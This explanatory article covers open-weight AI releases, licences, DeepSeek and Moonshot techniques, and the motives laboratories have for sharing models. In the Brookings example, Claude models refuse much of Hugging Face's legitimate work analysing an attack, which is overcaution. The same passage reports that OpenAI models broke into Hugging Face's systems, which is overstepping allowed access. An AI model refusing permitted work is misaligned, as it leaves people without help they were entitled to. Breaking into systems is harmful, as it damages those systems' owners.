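# Open release of AI models for research and reputation, and for national influence

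## What "open" means when an AI model is released

Open release of an AI model means that its developer publishes some or all of what it made while building the model, so that outsiders can study it, run it or build on it without asking each time. The practice comes from academic computer science, where researchers routinely publish their methods and code. Since 2023 it has spread to large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and companies in the United States, China and Europe now give away models that cost them a lot to train. Some governments want their country's models used abroad, while some officials worry about who will run them and for what purpose. Much of the disagreement over open release starts with the word "open", which people apply to releases that include very different things.

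### What a developer can publish

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm adjusts during training until the system predicts text well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

Developers build an AI system in stages, and each stage produces something they can publish or keep private. They first train a model on an enormous body of text. The result, called a base model, will continue any passage it receives, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The developers then train it further on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks where a program can check the result. The finished model can hold a conversation or carry out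 a job over many steps as an "agent". Finally, they build an application around the model, with a chat window, tools and monitoring.

| What the developer publishes | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|
| Paper describing the technique | Understand the method and try it on another model, after writing the code and paying for the training |
| Training code | Run the same procedure without guessing at details the paper leaves out |
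| Training data | Check what the model learned from and, with the code and enough computing power, rebuild it |
| Base model | Make a different finished model from the same starting point, far more cheaply than from nothing |
| Intermediate versions ("checkpoints") | Follow how an ability or a fault develops during training |
| Weights of the finished model | Run it privately, change what it does by further training (fine-tuning), or train another model on its outputs (distillation) |
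| Application or hosted service | Use the model, on terms the developer can change |

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host's. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. An open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild it.

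People still disagree about how much a developer must release for a model to count as open. The Open Source Initiative, which has long maintained the definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024 that requires detailed information about the training data but not the data itself. Some critics thought this too lenient. Everyday usage is even looser. Scientific American quotes China's president Xi Jinping calling for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a Shanghai conference where the exhibits included a model whose developer had promised to release only the weights. In the same article, James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, complains that people keep mixing up the terms and warns organisations to be careful with models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

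### Four releases compared

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, fills nearly every row of the table. Ai2 released the first version in February 2024 with its weights, training text, training and evaluation code, and hundreds of checkpoints, and has continued this practice since. An outsider with enough computing power can retrain OLMo from scratch, or search the training text for passages that match a sentence the model generated.

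The Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives its size as 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. In this design, called a mixture of experts, the model processes each fragment of text with a small part of its weights, so it runs faster than its size suggests, although the machine must still hold all of them. DeepSeek released the finished weights, an experimental version, several smaller models distilled from R1, and a paper on how it had taught a base model to reason by rewarding answers that a program could check. It had released the base model a month earlier. It did not release the training data or training code, so others could imitate the method but not repeat the training run. Within days, engineers at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models,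 had started a project to reconstruct the missing data and code.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss as two finished models, of roughly 117 and 21 billion parameters, with a document reporting their test results. It withheld the base models and training data and wrote little about the training. For a company that wants to run an assistant on its own machines, gpt-oss is about as open as R1, but researchers can learn much less about how OpenAI made it.

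Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists the weights, a technical report, fast code for the model's attention calculations, a library for communication within mixture-of-experts models, and tools for running agents at scale, but no training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies the download, uses the term "open-weight", and the company has not claimed that the model is more open than that.

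Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) places models on a spectrum from closed to open-source. Open-weight models fall in between because their weights are public but the methods behind them are not. This works as a first approximation and fits gpt-oss well, but it fits R1 badly because DeepSeek explained its method in enough detail for others to copy. The term "open-weight" means that the weights are available, regardless of how much explanation comes with them.

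### What licences allow

How much a downloadable model's licence permits is separate from how much the developer has published. DeepSeek released R1 under one of the most permissive licences but did not publish its training data.

That was the MIT licence, a short text that programmers have used for decades. Moonshot adapted it in 2025, and the adapted text, in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License*, keeps the original grant. It lets anyone, free of charge, use, copy, modify, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the work, provided that the copyright notice stays with it. The author gives no warranty. Apache 2.0, the licence of OLMo and gpt-oss, permits much the same and also explicitly grants patent rights.

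Meta wrote its own terms for Llama, the model family that helped make open weights popular in 2023. Most people could use Llama 2 for free, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence, and nobody could use Llama to improve a competing language model. Meta called this open source. SoylentNews' *Meta's AI research head wants open source licensing to change* reports that the terms did not meet the Open Source Initiative's requirements and that researchers at Radboud University called Meta's description misleading.

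Moonshot has moved from the first kind of licence towards the second. The programmer Simon Willison compares the two licences in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), a note from the day K3 was released. The 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added one condition to the MIT text: a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2". K3's licence drops the MIT name and requires any business that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. The newsletter Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Even so, on the day the weights came out, Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter,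 most of them at Moonshot's own price.

Meta chose the same figure for Muse Spark Open, its large open-weight model of October 2026. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a commercial licence before it sells access to the model. Meta now lets people distil the model and train variants from it, which reverses the restriction that annoyed researchers in 2023. An American and a Chinese company now have very similar terms, aimed at cloud hosts that might undercut them. These terms hardly affect a student or a hospital running the model on its own computers.

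### Why a developer cannot take a model back

The Indian Express notes that "released weights cannot be recalled." A downloaded model is an ordinary set of files, 1.56 terabytes in the case of K3, and it runs without contacting its maker. The developer can delete its own page, attach stricter terms to the next version or sue a company that breaks the licence, but none of that stops a copy on someone else's disk from working. The copyright grant in the Apache licence is also explicitly irrevocable.

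In February 2023, Meta offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers, under a licence that excluded commercial use. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating.

Open weights also change how safeguards work. The operator of a closed model can watch for misuse, close accounts and quickly fix a fault for every user. The developer of an open model has to build safeguards into the weights before release, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can try to train them out. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training for this reason, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). Moonshot intervened earlier in the process with Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, by removing cybersecurity data from the training. The resulting reduction in ability was modest. The released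 version solves 81% of the problems in a hard cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version, according to company figures reported in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

### Research releases and product releases

In a research release, a developer publishes material for other researchers, such as papers, techniques, code, data, and base or intermediate versions of a model. A product release is something ready to use, such as a finished assistant, an agent, an application, or a package with hosting and hardware.

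It is sometimes clear whether a model was released for research or as a product. In June 2024 Meta's research group FAIR published two sizes of Chameleon, a model that handles text and images together, under a research licence. La Nación's *Meta comparte los modelos y herramientas de IA* reported that FAIR held back the part that generates images. Few people would have built a business on that release. Amazon's Ergo, announced in December 2026, is clearly a product. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) describes it as a model for software development and company agents. It is free to download, and Amazon also sells access to it on its cloud at $1 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $3 per million of output. Amazon announced it together with a new chip system to run it faster.

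A finished model's weights belong to both categories, and most of the famous releases consist of just the weights. A researcher can study what happens inside R1 as it reasons, or test a new training method on it. A company can use the same file to answer customers. Brookings gives an example from July 2026, after OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with Claude models, which refused much of the work because analysing an attack resembled mounting one. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a compressed version made by Nvidia. Nvidia had used the weights as engineering material, and Hugging Face used them as a tool it needed that afternoon.

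As a result, people confuse the debate over whether publication helps science with the debate over whether a country gains anything when foreigners adopt its models. People on both sides of each debate cite R1 and K3, and a success in one is easily mistaken for evidence in the other. But a release can serve one goal without serving the other. A detailed paper with code, data and a base model would give researchers most of what they want but do little for national influence. A polished assistant with cheap hosting and no technical report might win users across a continent, though researchers would learn almost nothing from it about how to build one.

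"Research release" and "product release" are working labels that no licence or standards body defines, and one launch can contain both. Moonshot offered K3 through its own apps and its paid programming interface on 16 July 2026 and published the weights and the technical report on 27 July. For the eleven days in between, K3 was a closed product whose weights Moonshot had promised to release. The company repeated the sequence with K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the service in October and promised the weights by 4 November, and they appeared that day.

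### Who releases what at the end of 2026

The companies with the strongest models mostly keep them closed. Amazon's announcement of Ergo (2026) compares it with three closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which lead the open models on most of the harder tests. OpenAI and Google also publish families of open-weight models, but offer their most capable models only through their own services.

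Meta has changed course twice. Its Llama models were open-weight, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, available mainly inside Meta's own products. Fortune (2026) judged Muse Spark even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model for laptops, and promised the weights of a larger one. Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October.

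| Model | Developer | Weights published (2026) | Parameters, total and active | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | Meta, US | 10 August | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| K2-Horizon (largest) | IFM, Abu Dhabi | 4 September | 375 billion, 23 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 15 October | 816 billion, 42 billion | Meta's own, with a revenue threshold for hosts |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 4 November | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | Moonshot's own, with a revenue threshold for hosts |
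| Ergo | Amazon, US | 1 December | 1.1 trillion, 55 billion | Free, subject to an acceptable use policy |

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from an American company. If Amazon's comparison is right, that was true for about six weeks. In that comparison, both Ergo and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the American start-up Thinking Machines, beat Muse Spark Open on every coding test. Amazon ran most of those tests itself and had a model to promote, so the exact margins deserve some caution.

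In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot publish weights, as does Mistral in France. Nvidia plans to expand its Nemotron family, which includes the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026). There are also many smaller, more specialised models, such as IBM's for reading documents and Mistral's for searching images and video. Hugging Face counts more than three million public models on its site, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *Open source*.

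Few of the large releases claim to be open source in the full sense. One that does is K2-Horizon, from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of a university in Abu Dhabi. It is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. K2-Horizon came out on the same day as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and soon afterwards Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, listed about 410,000 downloads for GLM-5.3 and 1,200 for the largest K2-Horizon model. GLM-5.3 also scored higher on the index's measure of general ability, 48.6 against 37.8, which probably explains more of the gap in downloads than the licences do.

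## Why researchers say shared models and techniques speed up research

In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly every current language model, and their competitors built on it. Many researchers want laboratories to share today's models just as openly. The ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project, a campaign that the researcher Nathan Lambert launched in August 2025, makes their case. It calls the weights and data of open models "the core currency of recent AI research", because people use them to develop new designs and training methods. Ali Farhadi signed the project's statement as chief executive of Ai2. Other signatories include professors at Stanford and Berkeley, the head of Hugging Face and a research director at Nvidia. Hugging Face and Nvidia both benefit when more people build on open models.

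The campaign also wants the United States to catch up with China, but its argument about research would apply in any country.

### What sharing saves

Training a large base model costs millions of dollars, an expense that a research group can avoid by downloading one. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an unusually detailed breakdown of the cost of the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. About 96% of those hours went into the first stage of training, on ordinary text. Turning the result into an assistant took only 5,000 hours, or about $10,000. A university group that starts from the base model can therefore repeat this cheaper stage many times with different methods.

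The proportions are probably less extreme now. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a much longer finishing process, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilled them into one. The $5.576 million also excludes all earlier research and trial runs. The ATOM Project therefore calls the figure misleading and estimates that a laboratory needs at least 10,000 leading chips to develop models of this class.

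Published weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. For its V3 report, DeepSeek ran Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 base models through the same tests as its own, which was possible only because both companies had released the weights. Anyone can download all three models and repeat the comparison. Closed models are harder to compare. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on its earlier model, Moonshot left Claude 4 Opus out of one programming test because running it would have cost too much. Some checks also need the training data. A high score means little if the test questions were in the training text, and outsiders can search for them when that text is public, as it is for OLMo.

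A closed service mostly returns text, so it is of little use to researchers studying how a model arrived at its answer. With the weights, a researcher can record the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. With checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, the researcher can repeat the experiment at different points in training. An outsider can also replace part of the model and train the modified version a little more.

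The ATOM Project mainly argues that shared models let more people try ideas. It praises closed laboratories' work but argues that they "can only cover so many of the potential ideas", because they spend most of their resources on the next model they have to ship. Outsiders can work on ideas that may take two, five or ten years to pay off. The project's example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which DeepSeek used to train R1. Outside researchers mostly used Alibaba's Qwen models for this work, which were good at mathematics and code.

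Alibaba does not publish Qwen's training data, however, so groups that experiment on Qwen cannot easily tell whether an improvement comes from their new method or from something the model had already learned. Researchers can check this with fully open models, such as OLMo and Stanford's Marin, but most of these are smaller.

Model size matters a great deal to students and small teams. Meta's first Llama models became standard in research partly because they came in several sizes that fitted on common graphics chips. Small teams can sometimes run even very large models. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, mentions software that runs the complete V3 on a server costing about $10,000, at nearly 20 tokens a second. One person could use such a server to question the model and look inside it, but it is nowhere near powerful enough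 to train the model.

The ATOM Project wants a few well-funded laboratories to make base models and thousands of other people to do research on them. It warns against spreading money over many small training projects, because none would have enough chips. The other researchers who argue for sharing models don't expect small teams to train leading models either.

### Latent attention in numbers

DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention, a technique that reduces the memory a model needs while it reads and writes text, with its V2 model in May 2024. Other laboratories' use of the technique is easy to trace because they cite one another.

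A language model writes one token at a time. To choose the next token, it uses a mechanism called attention to draw on all the text so far. Each layer has many attention "heads" that run in parallel, and each head computes three short lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. The head compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value the head adds to its result.

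The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with every token, and Zhao and colleagues explain that fetching it from memory soon limits the model's writing speed more than the arithmetic does.

Under ordinary attention, the number of values to store for each token in each layer is

2 × number of heads × head size

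because every head keeps one key and one value. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads of size 128, so ordinary attention would need 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 values.

With latent attention, the model stores a compressed version instead. If *h* is the list of 7,168 numbers that represents a token at some layer, the model multiplies it by a learned matrix *D* to get a list of only 512 numbers, *c* = *Dh*, and stores *c*. Two other learned matrices later expand *c* into the keys (*Kc*) and values (*Vc*) for all 128 heads. DeepSeek trains these matrices together with the rest of the model, so training determines which information *c* keeps. The model also stores 64 numbers, shared by all the heads, that record the token's position in the text. The total is 512 + 64 = 576 values, about 57 times fewer than 32,768.

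The table applies this to a model with V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per value. The middle column shows grouped-query attention, a common compromise in which each group of heads shares one set of keys and values.

| | Ordinary attention | Grouped-query attention, 8 groups | Latent attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per token per layer | 32,768 | 2,048 | 576 |
| Memory per token | 4.0 MB | 250 KB | 70 KB |
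| Memory for 128,000 tokens | 512 GB | 32 GB | 9 GB |

An H800 chip has 80 GB of memory. With ordinary attention, processing one very long document for a single user would fill the memory of more than six of these chips, not counting the memory needed for the model itself.

The factor of 57 overstates DeepSeek's advantage over its main competitors, though, because they had already stopped using ordinary attention. Latent attention stores 3.6 times fewer values per layer than eight-group sharing. Zhao and colleagues find a bigger difference between real models: 70 KB per token for V3, 328 KB for Qwen2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. This is partly because the other two models have more layers.

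Sharing keys and values also makes a model somewhat worse. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that latent attention avoids this loss and even performs better than ordinary attention. DeepSeek's V3 report claims only that the two perform comparably. Even if that is all it achieves, latent attention gives developers a smaller cache than sharing does, without the loss in quality.

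### How other laboratories used it

ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, traces the idea for latent attention to one young researcher who had been studying how attention designs were changing. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months getting it to work. Another AI researcher told the interviewers that most companies would have rejected such a project because few people believed that changing attention would pay off. After DeepSeek released V2, other laboratories could read how the method worked and test a large model that used it, so they could skip the months of development and had much less reason to doubt that it would work.

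One of them, Moonshot, used latent attention in Kimi K2, released in July 2025. The model has the same number of layers and the same width as V3, and the paper *Kimi K2* credits DeepSeek for the design. Moonshot trained its own weights from scratch and changed several settings. It halved the number of attention heads to 64 and raised the number of experts, the blocks of weights that a mixture-of-experts model chooses between, from 256 to 384.

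Moonshot explains the second change in the report. Under latent attention, extra heads take up no more room in the cache because all heads use the same compressed list, but each one adds computation. With 128,000 tokens of text, going from 64 heads to 128 would have raised the computation needed to run K2 by 83%. Moonshot measured the benefit of extra heads by training pairs of smaller models at four computing budgets, with twice as many heads in one model of each pair. Doubling the heads reduced the error on unseen text by only 0.5% to 1.2%, so Moonshot left out the extra heads.

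Moonshot tested one of DeepSeek's design choices and published its findings, which other developers could then use. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model from the South Korean government's programme for a national AI model. The model's developers also chose 64 attention heads, citing Moonshot's findings as a reason.

DeepSeek, in turn, adopted a method that Moonshot had helped to develop, an optimiser called Muon. An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a model's weights after each batch of training text. Most laboratories, including DeepSeek for V3, used one called AdamW. In 2024 Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon as an alternative. It treats each matrix of weights as a whole and evens out the adjustment so that a few strong directions do not dominate it. Moonshot then tried Muon on a language model called Moonlight and found that the model learned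 substantially more than it did with AdamW from the same amount of computing. According to *Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI's announcement of its model of that name, Moonlight's design was similar to DeepSeek-V3's.

When Moonshot scaled this up to a 53-billion-parameter model in a trial, the scores that measure how well queries match keys quickly rose above 1,000, which can ruin a training run. A common remedy is to normalise the keys, but that does not work with latent attention because the software never writes out the full keys when the model runs. Moonshot therefore invented QK-Clip. After each training step, QK-Clip checks the highest score *S* in each head. If *S* is above a limit *τ*, it shrinks that head's query and key weights so that their product falls by a factor of *τ*/*S*. With the limit set at 100, Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error.

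DeepSeek switched to the Muon optimiser for most of V4. *DeepSeek-V4* scales Muon's adjustments the way Moonshot's Moonlight paper does, which let DeepSeek keep its old AdamW settings. DeepSeek also changed part of the calculation. It left out QK-Clip because normalising works in V4's new attention design. DeepSeek modified Muon again in September 2026, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports better results from adjusting each attention head's query weights separately.

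Smaller developers can now use these methods without much effort. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained with Muon and QK-Clip, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) announces support for both in Nvidia's widely used training library. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) presents a way to add latent attention to models that other people had already trained with ordinary attention, something nobody could do with access only through a chat service.

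The laboratories' citations leave little doubt that they borrowed from each other, but it is harder to say how much time this saved them. Lambert's July 2025 Interconnects article, *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, points out that K2 clearly beat V3 with a similar amount of computing. K2 took about 8% less computing than V3, estimated roughly by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens. But Moonshot also used a larger model and different data, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from published techniques.

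### Why the technique and the base model matter more than the product

Moonshot could have done all of this without using DeepSeek's chatbot. It needed the paper and good evidence that the method worked in a large model.

Techniques also last longer than products. Few people have reason to use the V2 assistant today, but Moonshot AI still uses a version of latent attention in 24 of the 93 layers of Kimi K3. DeepSeek itself now uses a newer attention design in V4, which also merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs only a tenth of the cache that V3.2 needed.

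The base model is the valuable part for researchers who work on later stages of training. The developer of a finished assistant has already chosen its tone, its way of reasoning and the requests it refuses. Someone comparing two methods of teaching a model to reason needs to start with a model trained with neither. DeepSeek published the V3 base model, which gave outsiders the starting point the company had used for R1. Moonshot released K2's base model along with the finished one and said it hoped researchers would use both. The ATOM Project would like developers to release the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well.

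Liang similarly said, in ChinaTalk's translation, that he wanted DeepSeek to focus on foundational models and new methods while other companies built products on top of them.

Researchers can learn from a product release even if the company keeps its training methods private, because nobody can run a model's weights without knowing its architecture. V4, for example, uses an attention sink, which lets an attention head give very little weight to any of the earlier text when none of it is useful. *DeepSeek-V4* credits the technique to academic work from 2024 and to a 2025 publication by OpenAI, whose open-weight gpt-oss models also use it.

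### What the argument assumes about secrecy

Supporters of sharing assume that when one laboratory keeps a technique secret, every other laboratory has to spend time and money rediscovering it. They also assume that this waste is greater than the secret's value to its owner.

In one interview, Liang called the advantages of closed development "temporary". He also said, "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost." The slower and more expensive copying is, the more secrecy harms research, but the more valuable the secretive company's lead becomes. Supporters of openness can reply that only one company benefits from the lead, while all its competitors have to duplicate the work. That is a good answer for the field as a whole, but it gives the company with the secret no reason to publish.

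The argument also assumes that laboratories would keep doing expensive research if they had to give away the results. DeepSeek could afford to because a hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for it and Liang was in no hurry to make money. A company that has to recover its training costs from customers can less easily give its results away, and Moonshot's stricter licence for K3 suggests that Moonshot is under this pressure. Some of what companies keep private also gets out anyway, because engineers change jobs and competitors can guess a lot from a product's speed and price. The more that leaks out, the less a formal publication adds. Even if sharing does speed up research, that is a benefit only if faster progress is desirable, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have questioned.

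In July 2024, Liang also roughly estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed four times as much computing as the best in the world to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. If he was right, and if most of the gap came from things the leaders had not published, then secrecy meant that everyone else needed much more computing. But he could not see inside the closed laboratories, and some of the gap may have come from experience that no paper would have passed on.

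## Why laboratories say open release earns reputation and talent

A company that publishes an expensive model saves its competitors money at its own expense. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, the economists Lerner and Tirole (2002) examined a similar puzzle in free software. They asked why thousands of excellent programmers wrote code for anyone to copy, when many of its users were well off or worked for very large companies. They did not think altruism fully explained this, because it was unclear why programmers would be more generous than people in other industries.

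Lerner and Tirole treated a contribution to open-source software as an investment. The programmer gives up time that she could have spent on paid work or her degree. She benefits immediately if she fixes a fault that was bothering her or enjoys the problem. Later she may get job offers, money from investors or the admiration of other programmers. They call the prospect of these later rewards the signalling incentive, because she earns them by showing how good she is.

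### What a release reveals about a laboratory

Lerner and Tirole expect this incentive to be strongest when the people who matter can see the work, effort makes a big difference to the result, and outsiders can judge talent from the result. Their examples include contributors to the Apache web server whom IBM and other companies later hired, and the founders of Sun, Netscape and Red Hat, who had first made their names in open source. According to the economist Spiegel, Hann and colleagues later found that Apache contributors who reached a higher rank in the project earned 13% to 27% more, after allowing for experience.

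AI laboratories easily meet the first condition. DeepSeek rarely spoke to the press in 2024, but anyone could read its paper on V2 and run the model. According to ChinaTalk, the chief analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis thought the paper might be the best of the year, and a former OpenAI employee used its training settings for his own models. Outsiders have more trouble seeing what each person did. In an open-source project they can look up who wrote which lines, but DeepSeek's report on V3 lists about 200 people alphabetically within each role. Readers can therefore tell that the company employs very good researchers, but not which ones to hire.

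The second condition holds less well for language models. Fixing a software fault takes little more than skill and time, but training a language model also takes chips and data. A laboratory with ten times as many chips may train a better model without having better researchers. A good model is stronger evidence of skill when chips are scarce, which is one reason the low cost DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run impressed people so much. A technique such as latent attention, which one researcher thought of and a small team made to work, is also clearer evidence of skill than a finished model.

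How much outsiders can learn about a laboratory's talent depends on what it publishes. Lerner and Tirole point out that people who can read a program's source code see whether the problem was hard and whether the programmer solved it cleverly. Outsiders who have only a model's weights can see that it works, but they cannot easily tell from test scores whether its developer invented a better way of training it or distilled a competitor's model. A laboratory that wants researchers' respect should therefore publish its methods along with the weights, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do. OpenAI, which had little need to prove that its researchers were good, revealed much less about how it made gpt-oss.

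Lerner and Tirole also expect people to compete for recognition by working on tools that other programmers use, and to neglect manuals, support and easy interfaces. DeepSeek fits this pattern fairly well. It has published a series of new model designs, while ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the company deliberately left many of its existing products unimproved.

### Why Liang Wenfeng gives models away

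In the July 2024 interview, the journalist asked Liang what would protect DeepSeek if others could copy latent attention. He answered that his team would, because it gained experience with each project and had learned how to innovate. He said the company lost nothing by publishing, and that engineers felt a great sense of accomplishment when others followed their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earned DeepSeek respect. He promised that the company would not switch to closed models.

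Liang's team for V2 was mostly new graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university, none of whom had returned from working or studying abroad. When the interviewer asked how such a quiet company could attract good people, Liang said they came to work on the hardest problems. He did not credit open release directly, but people outside DeepSeek learned which problems it was working on from what it published.

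A second account of Liang's thinking comes from a leaked transcript of his four-hour online meeting with investors, which began circulating in China in late July 2026. Sinocism (2026) published an English translation, and The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, translated some of the questions and answers. The Low Down warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording. ChinaTalk treats the transcript as his own words and says he was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round.

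In the transcript, Liang again begins with his staff. He says that DeepSeek has no formal targets and is held together by a shared purpose, which he thinks requires openness. He contrasts this with another company, its name blanked out in a Chinese copy, that seems to him to publish its models reluctantly. He also says the staff cheered in the company's group chat when he cut the price of one model to a quarter of what it had been. He believes that demand barely responds to price at this level, so doubling DeepSeek's prices would nearly double its income. If that is right, he is giving up a good deal of money, and in return he gets, among other things, a team that wants to stay.

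Liang's business argument is that if AI eventually accounts for a tenth of the economy, no company could keep a share that large for itself. A company that aimed for 5% of the world's output would lose to one content with 1%, which would lose to one content with 0.1%, and so on until a company asked for too little to survive. He concludes that a company should restrain itself from the start, and he regards open release as one form of restraint. But this is really an argument for low prices, because a company could charge very little for a closed model and be just as hard to undercut.

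Liang explains how DeepSeek can earn money from a model whose weights anyone may host. He sets prices so that a server earns back its purchase price in ten months. If the server lasts five years, it brings in about six times what it cost. Another host can undercut DeepSeek only if its own costs are below DeepSeek's price, and Liang says that large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would have costs several times higher than his. He concedes that other hosts could undercut DeepSeek if he were greedier. If DeepSeek charged a hundred times its costs, even a host that was twenty times less efficient could offer a lower price.

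Liang's margin of safety is narrower than he suggests. A host with three times DeepSeek's costs, charging the same prices, would need thirty months to earn back the cost of a server. Some companies might accept such a poor investment to bring customers to their other services. DeepSeek also publishes much of what it knows about running models cheaply, which should help hosts catch up. Liang replies that understanding a method is easier than organising a company to use it well, and that he would be glad to help others run DeepSeek's models.

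### What Moonshot's engineer added

Soon after Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, one of its engineers explained the decision in a personal blog post, whose Chinese title means roughly "After the release of Kimi K2: no longer just a chatbot". Kellogg quotes ChatGPT's translation of the relevant part in *fascinating blog by a developer on K2*, a thread on the social network Bluesky.

The engineer's first reason is "to gain reputation". He writes that K2 would have received much less attention if it had been available only as a closed service, and that people might have criticised it as they did xAI's Grok 4, which he thought was a good model. *'Another DeepSeek moment'* (Gibney, 2025), in the journal Nature, reported the excitement about K2 within two weeks of its release. We can't know whether a closed K2 would have passed unnoticed, but Moonshot was then far less famous than OpenAI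 or Google, and outsiders had more reason to try a model they could keep.

He also mentions help from other programmers. Within 24 hours of the release, people had adapted K2 to run with Apple's machine-learning software and compressed its weights to four bits each, work that Moonshot did not have enough staff to do itself. Companies cannot always count on such help. When Netscape opened part of its browser's code in 1998, outside developers sent in only about two dozen contributions in the first year. Lerner and Tirole mainly blame code too tangled for outsiders to work on in pieces, and think the way Netscape ran the project probably also made programmers suspicious. A model's weights are even harder to improve bit by bit, so volunteers mostly build things around the weights.

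He introduces his last reason with "more importantly", so the list is probably not a ranking. He argues that open release forces Moonshot to build a better model. A company with a closed chatbot can hide a mediocre model behind dozens of others, using hand-built rules to send each question to the model most likely to answer it well, because users see only the answers. People who download weights get a single model and will use it with software its developer has never seen, so the model has to be good by itself. Kellogg found this persuasive. The argument helps explain why Moonshot taught K2 to work with a huge variety of invented tools rather than just the ones in its own app.

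But public scrutiny can also tempt a company to make its model look better than it is. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for Llama 4 on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, not the one it published. Because the published version's weights were public, LMArena could test that version too, and it ranked far lower. The episode damaged Meta's reputation, which lends some support to the engineer's view that a company cannot easily hide an open model's weaknesses.

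### What companies sell alongside a free model

Lerner and Tirole describe a purely commercial motive as giving away the razor to sell the blades. Giving a product away makes sense when it raises profits on something else the company sells by more than the company could have earned by charging for the product. They therefore expect companies to be most tempted to do this when they are too small to compete in the product's market or are falling behind in it.

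Nvidia is the clearest case, since almost anyone who runs its free Nemotron models needs chips, and many will buy Nvidia's. Amazon rents out computers on which customers can run Ergo. DeepSeek and Moonshot sell access to the models they give away, which is riskier because any other host could compete with them.

Those hosts can also help a company that is short of chips. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3, because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve some of the people Moonshot had turned away. In return, under the licences that Willison compares, Moonshot asks K2's largest commercial users for publicity and K3's larger hosts for a commercial agreement.

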